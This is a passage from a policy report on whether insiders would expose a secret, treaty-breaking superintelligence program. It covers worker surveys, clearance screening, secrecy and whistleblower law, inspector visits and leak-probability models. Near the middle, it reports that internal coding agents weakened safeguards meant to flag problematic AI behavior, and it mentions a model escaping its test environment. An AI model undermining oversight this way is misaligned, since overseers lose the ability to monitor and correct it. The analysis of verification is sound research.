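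The group educated in China trusted the Chinese government, military and technology companies more than the group educated in the United States did, but it also trusted Western technology companies more. These answers don't suggest that its members had chosen one side. A security officer deciding whom to admit to a secret program would probably still pay more attention to their trust in the Chinese government.

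A foreign researcher who feels less loyalty to the United States would still find disclosure difficult. She may need the government's permission to stay in the country, and that government or her own may be able to put pressure on her relatives. Officials could also dismiss her report as espionage. A researcher from China would face that accusation almost automatically, even if she had told the truth to an international body.

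A program that admitted only citizens would avoid some of this risk, but the foreign employees left behind would notice if all their American colleagues moved to a new building and stopped talking about their work. Those employees would have no security clearance to lose if they told others what they had noticed.

### AI workers in China

An agreement between the United States and China would depend just as much on workers at Chinese companies, but hardly anything is known about their views. Zhang and colleagues received so few responses from researchers in China that they excluded this group when comparing trust in the two countries' armed forces. Most respondents with Chinese degrees must therefore have been working elsewhere, and people who leave a country may think differently from those who stay. The other three surveys concentrated on workers and students in North America.

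The protests and resignations that Western reporters have covered took place mainly at American companies. China has no independent unions, its censors can delete a post or an open letter, and a person who criticizes the armed forces may risk far more than a job. An observer abroad would see roughly the same silence whether Chinese staff admired their government's use of AI, hated it or rarely thought about it, so the silence is not evidence of either contentment or hidden dissent.

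This uncertainty could affect what Americans do. An American engineer might reason that if only workers in the United States speak out, whistleblowing will expose American violations but not China's. Many would already be suspicious of the Chinese government, which was the least trusted organization in the survey by Aiken and colleagues. Most respondents did not trust it at all to develop AI in the public interest.

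Evidence that China was complying with the treaty would weaken that reasoning. Chinese whistleblowers may never appear, so the evidence would have to come from inspections, satellites and intelligence. The engineer would also have to see it and find it credible. A secret American program could keep her away from Chinese colleagues and treaty inspectors, but it would have more trouble hiding inspection reports that the treaty body had published.

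## Who would be working inside a secret program

The staff of a secret government program would not be a cross-section of AI workers, so they could think very differently from the engineers who answer surveys or sign petitions. Some people would turn the job down, security officers would reject others, and some recruits would quit. Managers would then decide how much to tell those who stayed.

### Who applies

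People who approve of military work are more likely to volunteer for it. Across five hypothetical Pentagon contracts tested by Aiken and colleagues, 36% of respondents said they would express interest in joining the project, 24% would do nothing and 20% would avoid it. A manager could therefore fill a small team with volunteers without finding out which other employees objected.

Respondents with experience of Pentagon-funded work had more favorable views, perhaps because critics avoid such jobs or because contact with the Pentagon changes people's minds. Respondents who knew little about the Pentagon tended to be neutral, so contact had room to improve their opinion. Among those whose employers had done such work, 56% were describing a previous job, so the pattern is unlikely to come only from unhappy people quitting.

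The explanation matters to a treaty inspector. If selection is responsible, the critics have stayed out of defense work with their views unchanged, and few of them would ever learn a secret. If familiarity is responsible, a government could recruit people with doubts and expect some of those doubts to fade. Researchers would have to question the same engineers before and after they started defense work to separate the two effects, and none of the four surveys of AI workers did that.

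Secrecy also puts off some supporters. Clearance requirements bothered people who felt positive about Pentagon work more often than they bothered critics, who had bigger objections. Only one of the 17 critics chose them as a serious drawback. But respondents most often named interesting problems and access to unusual resources as the attractions of Pentagon work. A superintelligence project would offer plenty of both, so it could attract researchers with no special attachment to the armed forces.

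Recruiters would also have to decide how much to tell candidates about the project. If they say that it would break a treaty, objectors will stay away, but everyone who declines becomes a potential witness. If they describe it only as "advanced computing research", people who decline will have little to expose, but some who accept would have refused had they known its purpose.

Scher suggests sting operations that would make real recruiting for a covert project even riskier. Investigators would pose as recruiters to catch researchers willing to join. A researcher who received a genuine offer might then suspect a trap and report it to protect herself.

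### Who gets a clearance

American clearance investigations cover matters such as foreign ties, debts, drug use and criminal records. They would exclude many skilled researchers born abroad, but they don't directly test views on superintelligence. Security officers could also search social media and the public signature lists of open letters. That would identify the most open objectors, though about half of the early signers of the February 2026 letter on military AI withheld their names from the public.

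Polygraph tests would not reliably identify the remaining potential objectors. The CIA and the NSA require the tests for all their personnel, but Scher notes that scientists have not established that they work as a screening tool. Edward Snowden had passed his background checks before he took files from the NSA. Nobody has published a comparison of the views of cleared and uncleared AI workers, so it is unclear how many potential objectors a clearance process would remove.

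### Who leaves

Objectors tended to leave soon after their companies agreed to classified work in 2026. Four of the five people known to have resigned over military contracts that year had left, given notice or stopped working within about two months of their company's deal, probably before they could learn anything secret.

Andreas Kirsch, who resigned from Google DeepMind in October, is the most relevant case for a secret superintelligence program. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026) relays a BBC interview in which Kirsch said that Google's oversight was inadequate both for classified military AI and for developing superintelligence safely in the future. Someone with both concerns would be a promising source inside a covert project, but is among the people least likely to work on one.

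Still, resignations remove few of the objectors. Roughly 1,000 people signed the Google letter against classified work, and four are known to have resigned. Even if ten times as many had left, about 960 would have stayed. Managers may not know what those people think now, because frightened employees are hard to tell apart from contented ones. According to 王, Liguori told the BBC that people at Google were afraid of retaliation and felt watched.

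To illustrate how these steps could combine, suppose recruiters approach 1,000 researchers, 300 of whom would object to a secret program that broke a treaty.

| Step | Objectors | Others | Objectors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters approach 1,000 researchers | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| One in ten objectors and half of the others apply | 30 | 350 | 8% |
| Security officers reject half of the objectors and a fifth of the others | 15 | 280 | 5% |
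| A third of the remaining objectors quit | 10 | 280 | 3% |

The objectors' share falls by nearly nine-tenths, so the original 30% would be a very poor guide to the final staff. But ten objectors remain, and 710 people outside the program have had some contact with it. Different guesses would change the result a lot. If no objectors applied, for example, there would be none to screen out. The ten might also keep quiet, because disliking a project is much easier than exposing it.

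### Why some doubters would remain

A government in a hurry could not be very selective about whom it hired. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. A program that refused to hire the more than 1,300 people who signed the July 2026 letter on slowing AI development would lose a considerable part of the field, including some who might have been happy to work for the government.

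Recruits can also change their minds after they join. Jacob Coxon and Sofia Liguori each spent about three years in the industry before resigning in protest, and both might have passed a loyalty screening on their first day. In a secret program, a frightening test result could change the mind of someone who had been enthusiastic for years and by then knew a great deal about the program.

People who left a secret program or never joined it could still help inspectors. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who had no involvement in the Manhattan Project, noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin about it. A similar silence among AI researchers would be weaker evidence of a secret program today, because frontier labs already keep much of their research private and people often drop out of public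 view when they take a better-paid job.

The public record could also help inspectors in interviews. A government might hide its most important researchers and send other people instead. Baker and colleagues suggest checking each person's publications and social media, and testing whether they know what someone in their job should know. Any impostors would be taking part in the deception, so they could expose it.

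### What each insider could see

Managers can limit what insiders know through compartmentalization, giving each worker only the information needed for one task. To recognize a violation, a worker needs to know both what the machines are doing and what the agreement allows or her government has declared. A researcher may know she is training an enormous model but believe inspectors have approved it, while a diplomat may know exactly what the government declared but never have seen the data center.

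Baker and colleagues list the kinds of employees who would have information about different violations. The table below groups those jobs and adds examples of what the people who hold them might notice and miss.

| Role | What they might notice | What they might not know |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on the forbidden model | Its size, methods and test results | Where the machines are, and what the government declared |
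| Researchers on a permitted project used as cover | Changes that make no technical sense | What the changes are hiding |
| Specialists who defeat monitoring devices | That somebody is deceiving the inspectors | What the hidden computing is for |
| Officials who order or coordinate the violation | Most of the plan | The technical details |
| Data center operators, maintenance staff and guards | The number of machines, how hard they run and who visits | Which model is running |
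| Construction crews, and suppliers of chips and power | A new site, large deliveries or a sudden demand for electricity | What the site is for |
| Finance, procurement and legal staff | Purchases that match no declared project | Whether the work breaks the agreement |

Researchers know the most about the model, but they may use the machines remotely without knowing where they are. Data center staff know the address, which may be more useful to an inspector, and can see how much electricity the machines draw. Baker and colleagues say that power use may help distinguish developing a model from running an existing one, although it is too rough a guide to be conclusive alone. An electrician without AI expertise could therefore see a sign of a forbidden training run that a researcher working remotely could not.

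A government has less control over who finds out about a secret AI program at a utility or chip company than inside the program itself. The supplier's engineers took their jobs to deliver power or hardware, and the program's recruiters never tested their loyalty. But everything they see may have an innocent explanation, such as a large order from an ordinary cloud company. Inspectors also couldn't practically interview everyone. Baker and colleagues note that the chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000 employees, so inspectors would have to focus on the most relevant ones and might miss someone.

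A government would find it especially hard to hide a secret program from the specialists who defeat monitoring devices, because their job is to deceive inspectors. They also come from a small field. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has perhaps 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, and that the handful of groups that are very good at attacking hardware know one another. Inspectors might be able to identify most of the leading researchers and give each a chance to report any secret work. A government could respond by training its own specialists inside an intelligence agency, but that would take time.

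The surveys and protests of AI workers provide almost no evidence about several of these groups. None of the four surveys covered what guards, electricians or procurement lawyers would do about a secret data center. These workers may have no opinion about superintelligence, and their reasons for speaking or staying silent could be quite different from a researcher's.

### When AI does the research

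Automation could greatly reduce the number of researchers who might witness a secret program. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18. OpenAI estimated that in October its AI agents completed, without human help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the increases can't be attributed to better agents alone.

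Which tasks agents take over matters as well as how many. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. A person who monitors a training run can hardly avoid noticing that it exists, so if an agent takes over that job, the program has one fewer potential witness where a violation is easiest to see.

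OpenAI also asked its researchers to choose, hypothetically, between giving up colleagues and giving up agents. The median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents. If that trade were realistic, a secret program that once needed 300 researchers might manage with 180. However, OpenAI said that humans remained central to AI development in 2026, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

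A much smaller team could contain no objectors. In the invented example above, ten of the 290 people left at the end were objectors. If the government needed only 30 people and picked them at random from the 290, it would have about a one-in-three chance of picking no objectors. In practice, it would pick the people it trusted most, which would improve its chances further.

Scher expects that once AI can do the research, a violator will need only computing capacity. AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers. But people still have to make, install, power and guard the chips they run on. Automation could therefore make inspectors rely more on data center and supply staff, the group whose willingness to speak has been studied least.

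Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of making the AI systems themselves report violations. An agreement could require developers to train every automated AI engineer to refuse to help with a violation and to try to alert inspectors. If a manager asked such a system to write code for a forbidden training run, it would decline and send a warning.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that people could remove this behavior or never train it in. They reply that anyone who did so would be another potential witness, but a government might need only a few trusted engineers to do it. The government could also keep the agent on an isolated network with no way to reach inspectors, or tell it that inspectors had already approved the run. Agents might not protect a system meant to catch wrongdoing, either. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October that two of its internal coding agents had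 weakened safeguards designed to flag problematic AI behavior.

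## Secrecy law, retaliation and protected channels

Legal protection matters most to people inside a secret program who want to report it but are afraid to. Since 2025 the law has improved for lab employees worried about their own company. It has hardly changed for people with clearances, and an American who reported a classified program to an international body would have no legal protection.

### What each kind of disclosure can cost

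| What the worker reveals | Main US law | Maximum sentence | Who may lawfully receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential company information | Contract law | No prison, but dismissal or a lawsuit | Usually regulators and police |
| A trade secret | Economic Espionage Act of 1996 | 10 years, or 15 if meant to benefit a foreign government | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence, to report a suspected violation of law |
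| A defense secret, to a reporter | Espionage Act of 1917 | 10 years for each count | An inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee |
| A defense secret, to a foreign government | Espionage Act of 1917 | Life, or death in some cases | Nobody abroad without official permission |

Defying a company can cost a worker money even when it isn't a crime. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of OpenAI equity by refusing to promise not to criticize the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Disclosing trade secrets can be a crime, but in 2016 Congress added an exception for confidential reports to federal, state and local officials. The exception doesn't cover disclosures to reporters, foreign governments or international inspectors.

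The Espionage Act is older than the modern classification system, so it refers to "information relating to the national defense" rather than to classified files. Courts have interpreted that phrase broadly, and a government project to build superintelligence would almost certainly fall within it. One section makes it a crime to willfully pass such information to anyone not entitled to receive it. Good motives are little help, because judges have generally refused to let defendants argue that the public needed to know. In 2018 a judge sentenced Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, to 63 months in prison for sending a news site a single classified report on Russian election hacking.

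A harsher section applies to people who pass defense information to a foreign government or its citizens with reason to believe that it will harm the United States or help a foreign nation. An engineer who told treaty inspectors about a hidden training run could easily fit that description, since most of the inspectors would be foreign citizens and their governments would benefit from knowing. She could be convicted even if she believed she was helping Americans too, because an expected benefit to a foreign nation is enough.

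Other countries have punished similar disclosures severely. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's secret nuclear site at Dimona, gave photographs of it to the *Sunday Times* in 1986. Israeli agents abducted him in Italy before the newspaper published the story, and he spent 18 years in prison.

### Complaining inside the government

An American with a clearance can complain lawfully if the complaint stays inside the government. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 set out the steps for employees and contractors of intelligence agencies. The employee takes an "urgent concern" to the agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. If it does, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. If the inspector general rejects it, the employee may approach the committees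 herself. She must first notify the head of the agency, who might be running the secret program she is reporting, and follow instructions on how to contact the committees securely.

The term "urgent concern" includes serious violations of law but excludes differences of opinion about public policy. Secretly breaking a Senate-approved treaty might well qualify, while breaking a political promise to China probably would not. Officials can use this distinction to block a complaint. In 2019 an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, and the inspector general judged the complaint credible and urgent. The Justice Department disagreed, and the acting director of national intelligence withheld the complaint from Congress until the dispute became public. Trump later dismissed that inspector general, and in January 2025 about 17 more across the government.

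If staff from AI companies are instead working for an ordinary defense contractor, a separate law protects them when they tell Congress or an inspector general about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, but it excludes work for intelligence agencies.

Neither route extends to a foreign or international body. Inspectors general and the intelligence committees are part of the American government and are allowed to receive secrets. A treaty inspector would normally have no American clearance, and an inspector general can't authorize an employee to talk to a treaty inspector.

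A member of Congress could still make the information public, because the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in legislative proceedings. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this protection in 1971 when he read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. But the committee the worker told might approve of the program and keep quiet. She would then have no lawful options left, and her superiors might know she had reported it.

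Congress could solve this problem by exempting reports to treaty inspectors from the Espionage Act when the United States joins an agreement. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require members to prevent the prosecution of informants. But American courts often decline to enforce a treaty until Congress passes a law to carry it out, so an engineer who relied on the draft's wording alone could still go to prison.

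### Laws written for AI workers

Newer laws protect AI workers mainly from retaliation by their employers. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the Institute for Law & AI, identifies section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code as the most important older law for staff at frontier labs. The section forbids employers to punish people for reporting a violation of any law, whether to the government or inside the company. It does not protect someone who reports a serious danger that breaks no law.

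California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, partly fills that gap. Since January 2026, it has protected certain employees from being fired for reporting a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But the danger has to be "catastrophic", which Sayidali and colleagues summarize as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The law also protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out most of a lab's staff. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards.

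SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. Federal lawyers who considered a secret program legal could therefore argue that the law doesn't protect anyone who reports it. In any case, a state law can't authorize the disclosure of classified information.

The European Union's general whistleblower rules have covered people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protections*. Those rules protect contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. They also allow someone to go to the press if the authorities fail to act, which is close to what the right to warn letter requested. In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened an encrypted online tool for anonymous reports. But the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes,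 and the whistleblower rules leave each country's laws on classified information in place. Google DeepMind's staff in London come under British law instead.

The United States had no federal equivalent as of August 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and 22 groups supported it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Legisletter's *S. 1792* still listed the bill as in committee in June 2026. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, which also covered contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. If Congress passes neither version before its new members take office in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the protections.

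The bill would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues apply the bill to the Hugging Face attack. Suppose an OpenAI employee had foreseen that a model could break out of its test environment and had warned a government body. It is unclear whether existing law would have protected her, but the bill would have. But it would not change the Espionage Act or protect people who report to a treaty body.

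Even under a broad law, a worker has to show why she lost her job. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and neither can colleagues deciding whether to raise a concern of their own.

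It can also be hard to know when contact with an outsider is allowed, as the October dismissals at OpenAI suggest. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026) points out that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers two days after signing the White House Accord. The accord included a commitment to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Mikita Balesni, one of the three, says he was told that he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". OpenAI maintains that the three mishandled sensitive information. If inspectors had to rely on voluntary contact of this kind, a government could punish an informant for breaking a procedure and deny that her report was the reason.

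### Whether workers trust their channels

Almost nobody has measured whether lab staff know about and trust the reporting channels they already have. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders who want to raise concerns, has invited employees of six frontier developers to take a survey and plans to publish a report. For now, the best evidence comes from interviews.

Many of the current and former insiders interviewed for *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about it. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A law against dismissal could do little to prevent such consequences. People who agree to such interviews may be unusually dissatisfied, so their answers can't show how common distrust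 is.

Some companies list legal and human resources departments and direct reports to a supervisory authority as official routes for raising concerns, according to their answers in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). But Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter after the group asked the company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblower channels.

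No public totals show how often staff have used the new legal protections. SB 53 requires California's attorney general to start publishing anonymized figures in 2027, and the EU's protection for reports under the AI Act is only a few months old.

Anonymous disclosure has become common. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* describes 30 selected cases between March 2025 and February 2026, 16 of them about AI safety. There were more anonymous cases in that one year than named cases AIWI had documented over nearly a decade. AIWI notes that the insiders in these anonymous cases raised their concerns through journalists. In a random sample of 30 well-known whistleblowers from other fields, only 13% reported anonymously, though people who hide their names are less likely to become well known.

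AIWI chose its cases, and most of that year came before SB 53 took effect, so the cases can't show whether the law has failed. They do show that some insiders will speak without strong legal protection if they think nobody can identify them. So if disclosure depends on protection, hiding an informant's identity may matter more than compensating her after she loses her job. This is a problem for inspectors, because anonymity is hardest to provide in a small, closely watched team.

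### A private visit to the inspectors

Existing arms control agreements offer few models for protecting informants. Scher and colleagues point out that nothing in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or its inspection system would protect an informant from her own government. Their draft agreement would protect employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and anyone else with relevant information, and would make mistreating an informant a violation.

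Baker and colleagues focus on how the informant would send a message. A government could intercept or alter the message and then punish her for sending it. Encrypted messages and Tor, software that hides who is communicating with whom, are little use to someone whose government films her desk or has tampered with her computer. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that employees regularly visit a building that the verifying body has physically secured, such as an office near their workplace. The agreement would oblige the government to send them, so a visit would not single anyone out.

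As an invented example, an engineer schedules the work at a declared data center with 10,000 H100 chips. Her government has declared that all of them ran an existing chatbot from March to May, but she knows that 1,000 spent six weeks training a new model. By the figures in the draft agreement, 16 H100 chips would need two years to reach its limit on training. Her 1,000 chips would pass the limit in about 12 days, and after six weeks they would have exceeded it by a factor of about 3.6. If the inspectors used the methods that Baker and colleagues describe, her visit might go like this:

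1. The government sends her and 40 colleagues to the secured office over the course of a week.

2. She reads the declarations about her own work on a computer. A representative of each side makes sure she does nothing else with it, but neither can see her screen or keyboard.

3. She finds the entry for March to May. Until then she may have assumed that the inspectors had approved the training run.

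4. She talks to an inspector in private. Both sides have agreed beforehand on what the inspector may ask, including whether the declaration matches what she saw.

5. She says that 1,000 chips were doing something else for six weeks, and gives the dates. She may describe the violation and suggest where to look, but may not hand over the model, its training data or its code.

6. She leaves after 30 minutes, the same length of time as everyone else.

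Her safety then depends on what the inspectors do. If they arrive the following morning and ask for the records of those 1,000 chips, her managers will want to know who talked. The inspectors could instead request three months of power and scheduling records from several data centers, which would look more like a routine check.

Such discretion would be difficult under the draft by Scher and colleagues, because her own government, if it were the United States or China, would receive the content of her report. Once both countries had agreed to an inspection, the government would have 24 hours to open the site. Inspectors could meanwhile watch the site and search vehicles leaving it, but they would struggle to stop someone inside from deleting files.

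### Rewards and asylum

Baker and colleagues would also pay people who report violations, but only when inspectors can confirm the report independently. This condition is meant to discourage people from inventing violations. Like Scher, they take the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a model. The Commission sets awards as a share of penalties and awarded about $600 million in 2023. A hidden training run would not automatically produce a fine, so the members of the agreement would have to find the money elsewhere.

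The asylum that Scher and colleagues propose would come with safe-conduct travel documents and help with secure transit. The Refugee Convention of 1951 might need an amendment before exposing an AI program counted as grounds for asylum. American law has precedents for such an offer. A 1949 law let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. Both let the United States take in people with a rival's secrets or expertise, and an informant's own government could easily see an offer of asylum from China as an attempt to do the same.

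A cash reward would look even more like a bribe to defect, and the whistleblower article in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues doesn't offer one. Leaving money out makes the agreement easier to sign, but it removes an incentive that might persuade someone to speak up if they have doubts about the program and little attachment to the government.

Scher suggests appealing to loyalty by having national leaders publicly declare that taking part in a covert project is a serious offense, even if a superior orders it, and encourage people to report any such project. In 1973, CIA director James Schlesinger ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter, and they produced hundreds of pages, later known as the "family jewels". A leader who intended to cheat could make such a declaration insincerely, but a worried subordinate could still point to it as an official order.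 If a similar order covered reports to treaty inspectors, she would be less likely to feel like a traitor for making one.

### How a government could defeat the visits

Baker and colleagues argue that if a government refused to send its staff, inspectors could presume a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, or the agreement could make refusal itself a violation. They also think governments may accept these visits more readily than espionage. Agreeing on the questions beforehand offers some reassurance, because employees could tell their government if an inspector pressed them for industrial secrets.

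A cleverer government would cooperate with the inspectors but limit who knew about the violation. In the example above, it could have five trusted people schedule those 1,000 chips and tell the engineer that the machines were under repair. She would visit the inspectors, read the declaration and honestly find little wrong with it. The inspectors could insist on seeing the five, but the government would have chosen them partly because they were willing to lie.

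Baker and colleagues concede that a government might achieve "sufficient compartmentalization and employee loyalty for all accomplices to lie", and that rewards and asylum might not be enough to prevent it. Protection could help people who fear superintelligence act on that fear, but it could not create the fear in someone who thought the program was necessary.

The visits would probably work best with people outside the trusted core. If 400 technicians could have noticed an unexplained rise in power use, a report of it would not reveal which of them had talked. The technicians would know less than the five schedulers, but a date and the name of a building might be enough to start an inspection.

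## Estimating the chance that someone speaks

One credible report could start an inspection, so a forecast for a secret program needs to include the chance that at least one insider speaks. That chance depends on how many people know something worth reporting, how likely each of them is to report it, and how often colleagues make the same decision. Analysts can make a reasonable guess at the number of people, but they have very little evidence about the other two factors.

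### At least one among many

Suppose n people know about a violation, each has the same probability p of reporting it before the program ends, and nobody's decision affects anyone else's. One person stays silent with probability 1 − p. Independent probabilities multiply, so all n stay silent with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance that at least one speaks is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.001, the chance that someone speaks is about 3% for a team of 30, 25% for 287 people (as many as OpenAI named as contributors to GPT-4) and 71% for 1,254 (as many as Google DeepMind named for Gemini). These figures are illustrations, because no evidence puts p at 0.001. For 287 people, the chance would be 94% if p were 0.01 and about 3% if it were 0.0001.

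### When colleagues decide alike

People in a secret program would not decide independently whether to speak. The same recruiters would have chosen them, and the same managers would have told them that a rival had cheated first. If that claim persuades one engineer, it will probably persuade most of her colleagues.

Suppose there are 100 secret programs with 287 staff each. In 98 of them, everyone is too loyal to ever speak. In the other two, each person has a 5% chance of speaking. The average chance per person is still one in 1,000, but only two programs can leak, so the chance that any given program leaks is about 2%, instead of the 25% it would be if every person independently had a one in 1,000 chance. Adding staff would barely raise the 2%, as long as the new staff in the 98 loyal programs were loyal too.

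A beta distribution describes the same idea more smoothly by spreading probability over all the values that p might have in a group. With parameters 0.01 and 9.99, the average is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 9.99) = 0.001, but p is close to zero in most groups and much higher in a few. Each person's silence is therefore a sign that the group is loyal. The first person has a one in 1,000 chance of speaking, but if 286 people have kept quiet, the chance for the 287th is only 0.01 ÷ 296, or about one in 30,000. Multiplying the 287 chances of silence gives a 96.6% chance that everyone stays silent, which leaves a 3.4% chance of disclosure.

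| People who know | Chance if they decide independently | Chance if willingness is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3% | 1.4% |
| 287 | 25% | 3.4% |
| 1,254 | 71% | 4.8% |

Those parameters are an extreme choice. A beta distribution with parameters 1 and 999 has the same average but varies much less between groups. It gives a 22% chance that at least one of 287 people speaks. No data on secret programs show which version is closer to the truth.

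Whistleblowing seems to cluster within organizations. At least 67% of the cases that Beri and Baker studied involved an organization that had already had a whistleblower, and at least 53% involved one that later had another. Most of the organizations were large, so some repeats would have happened by chance.

### Why protest rates are the wrong input

During the 2026 protests at Google, about 0.5% of employees signed the letter against classified work, and about one in 50,000 is known to have resigned in protest. Either rate might look like an estimate of p. For 287 people, the formula gives a 76% chance of disclosure using the first rate and 0.6% using the second.

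Neither act was a disclosure. Both rates are shares of a workforce that mostly had no connection to the contract, whereas a government would have picked everyone inside a secret program. The rates also measure the reaction to a single decision, while an insider might have several years to change her mind.

A defensible estimate of p would use data on people who knew a comparable secret. It would divide the number who disclosed the secret by the number who knew it, and then by the years they had known it.

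### Grimes's leak rates

The best-known attempt to measure such a rate is a study of conspiracy theories, *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016), which tested whether a faked moon landing or a suppressed cancer cure could have stayed secret. Grimes took three real secrets that insiders had exposed and assumed that each had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. From that he calculated the yearly chance that any one person would leak, on purpose or by accident.

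| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Yearly rate per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the NSA's internet surveillance program | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ (about 1 in 240,000) |
| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ (about 1 in 240,000) |
| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ (about 1 in 4,100) |

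The result implies that a program of a few hundred people would probably stay secret, although journalists took it as proof that big secrets come out. Grimes calculated that, at the lowest rate, 2,531 people could keep a secret for five years with no more than a 5% chance of exposure. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Ross (2022) applied the same rate to 100 people and found only about a 4% chance of exposure in a century.

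Readers found a mathematical error within days. For groups that shrink as members die, Grimes's curves showed the chance that the secret had already come out falling over time, which is impossible. nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, traced this to an equation that treated a changing rate as constant. In March 2016, Grimes published *Correction*, which replaced the equation. The rates in the table and the results for groups of constant size did not change. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, reused the lowest rate with the corrected formula.

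Grimes's data are a more serious problem than his equation. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objected that Grimes counted the NSA's entire staff of 30,000 for PRISM, when only hundreds or even tens of people might have known about it. If 300 people knew, Grimes's method gives a rate 100 times higher, about 1 in 2,400. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argued that the size of an institution is not even a rough guide to how many people know its secrets.

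Both critics also pointed out that all three secrets came out, which biases the estimate in the opposite direction, making it too high. If nine similar programs stayed hidden for every one that an insider exposed, the true rate would be about a tenth of the calculated one. Grimes accepted that this bias was possible but thought his generous staff counts more than made up for it. Nobody can check whether he is right, because the number of programs that remain secret is unknown.

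Hagen also relays the philosopher M Dentith's observation that none of the three people who exposed these secrets had taken part in the wrongdoing. They had come across it through their jobs. If secret AI programs are similar, counting only the researchers building the forbidden model would leave out some of the most likely informants.

### Scientists who exposed their own state's weapons

Secret weapons programs are a closer comparison than a surveillance program or a crime laboratory, and scientists or technicians have exposed several of them.

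Mordechai Vanunu was one of about 2,700 people employed at Dimona, around 150 of whom had access to the underground plant that made material for bombs. He spoke to the *Sunday Times* in 1986, the year after he left, when Israel had been making plutonium at Dimona for roughly 20 years. Israel had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so he was not reporting a breach of it. He spent 18 years in prison for the disclosure, nearly 12 of them in solitary confinement.

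Vil Mirzayanov was a chemist at the Soviet institute that developed the Novichok nerve agents from 1971 onward. His department checked that foreign spies could not detect traces outside chemical weapons facilities, and he found toxic substances there at 80 times the safe limit. In September 1992, while Russia was preparing to sign the Chemical Weapons Convention, he and Lev Fyodorov, a chemist from another institute, described the program in a Moscow weekly. The authorities charged Mirzayanov with treason and held him in Lefortovo prison, but the case collapsed and he moved to the United States in 1995. At least two other people who had worked on the agents, Andrei Zheleznyakov and Vladimir Uglev, spoke to the press within months of his article. After 21 years of silence, at least three people from the program spoke within a year, as one would expect if willingness to speak is correlated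 among colleagues.

Vladimir Pasechnik's case is the closest parallel to exposing a secret AI program that breaks a treaty. The Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then built the largest biological weapons program in history. Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian organization that ran much of it, employed about 30,000 people at its peak. Pasechnik directed one of its institutes, which had a staff of about 400. In October 1989, after some 15 years of secrecy, he defected to Britain during a trip to France and told British intelligence what he knew. He spent the rest of his life in England. A second senior scientist, Ken Alibek, left for the United States in 1992.

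Each program's rough yearly rate per person is one disclosure divided by the number of people times the years of secrecy. The broad count includes the whole organization, and the narrow count includes only the people closest to the secret or to the person who spoke. Reliable staff numbers for the Novichok work are hard to find, so both of its counts are guesses.

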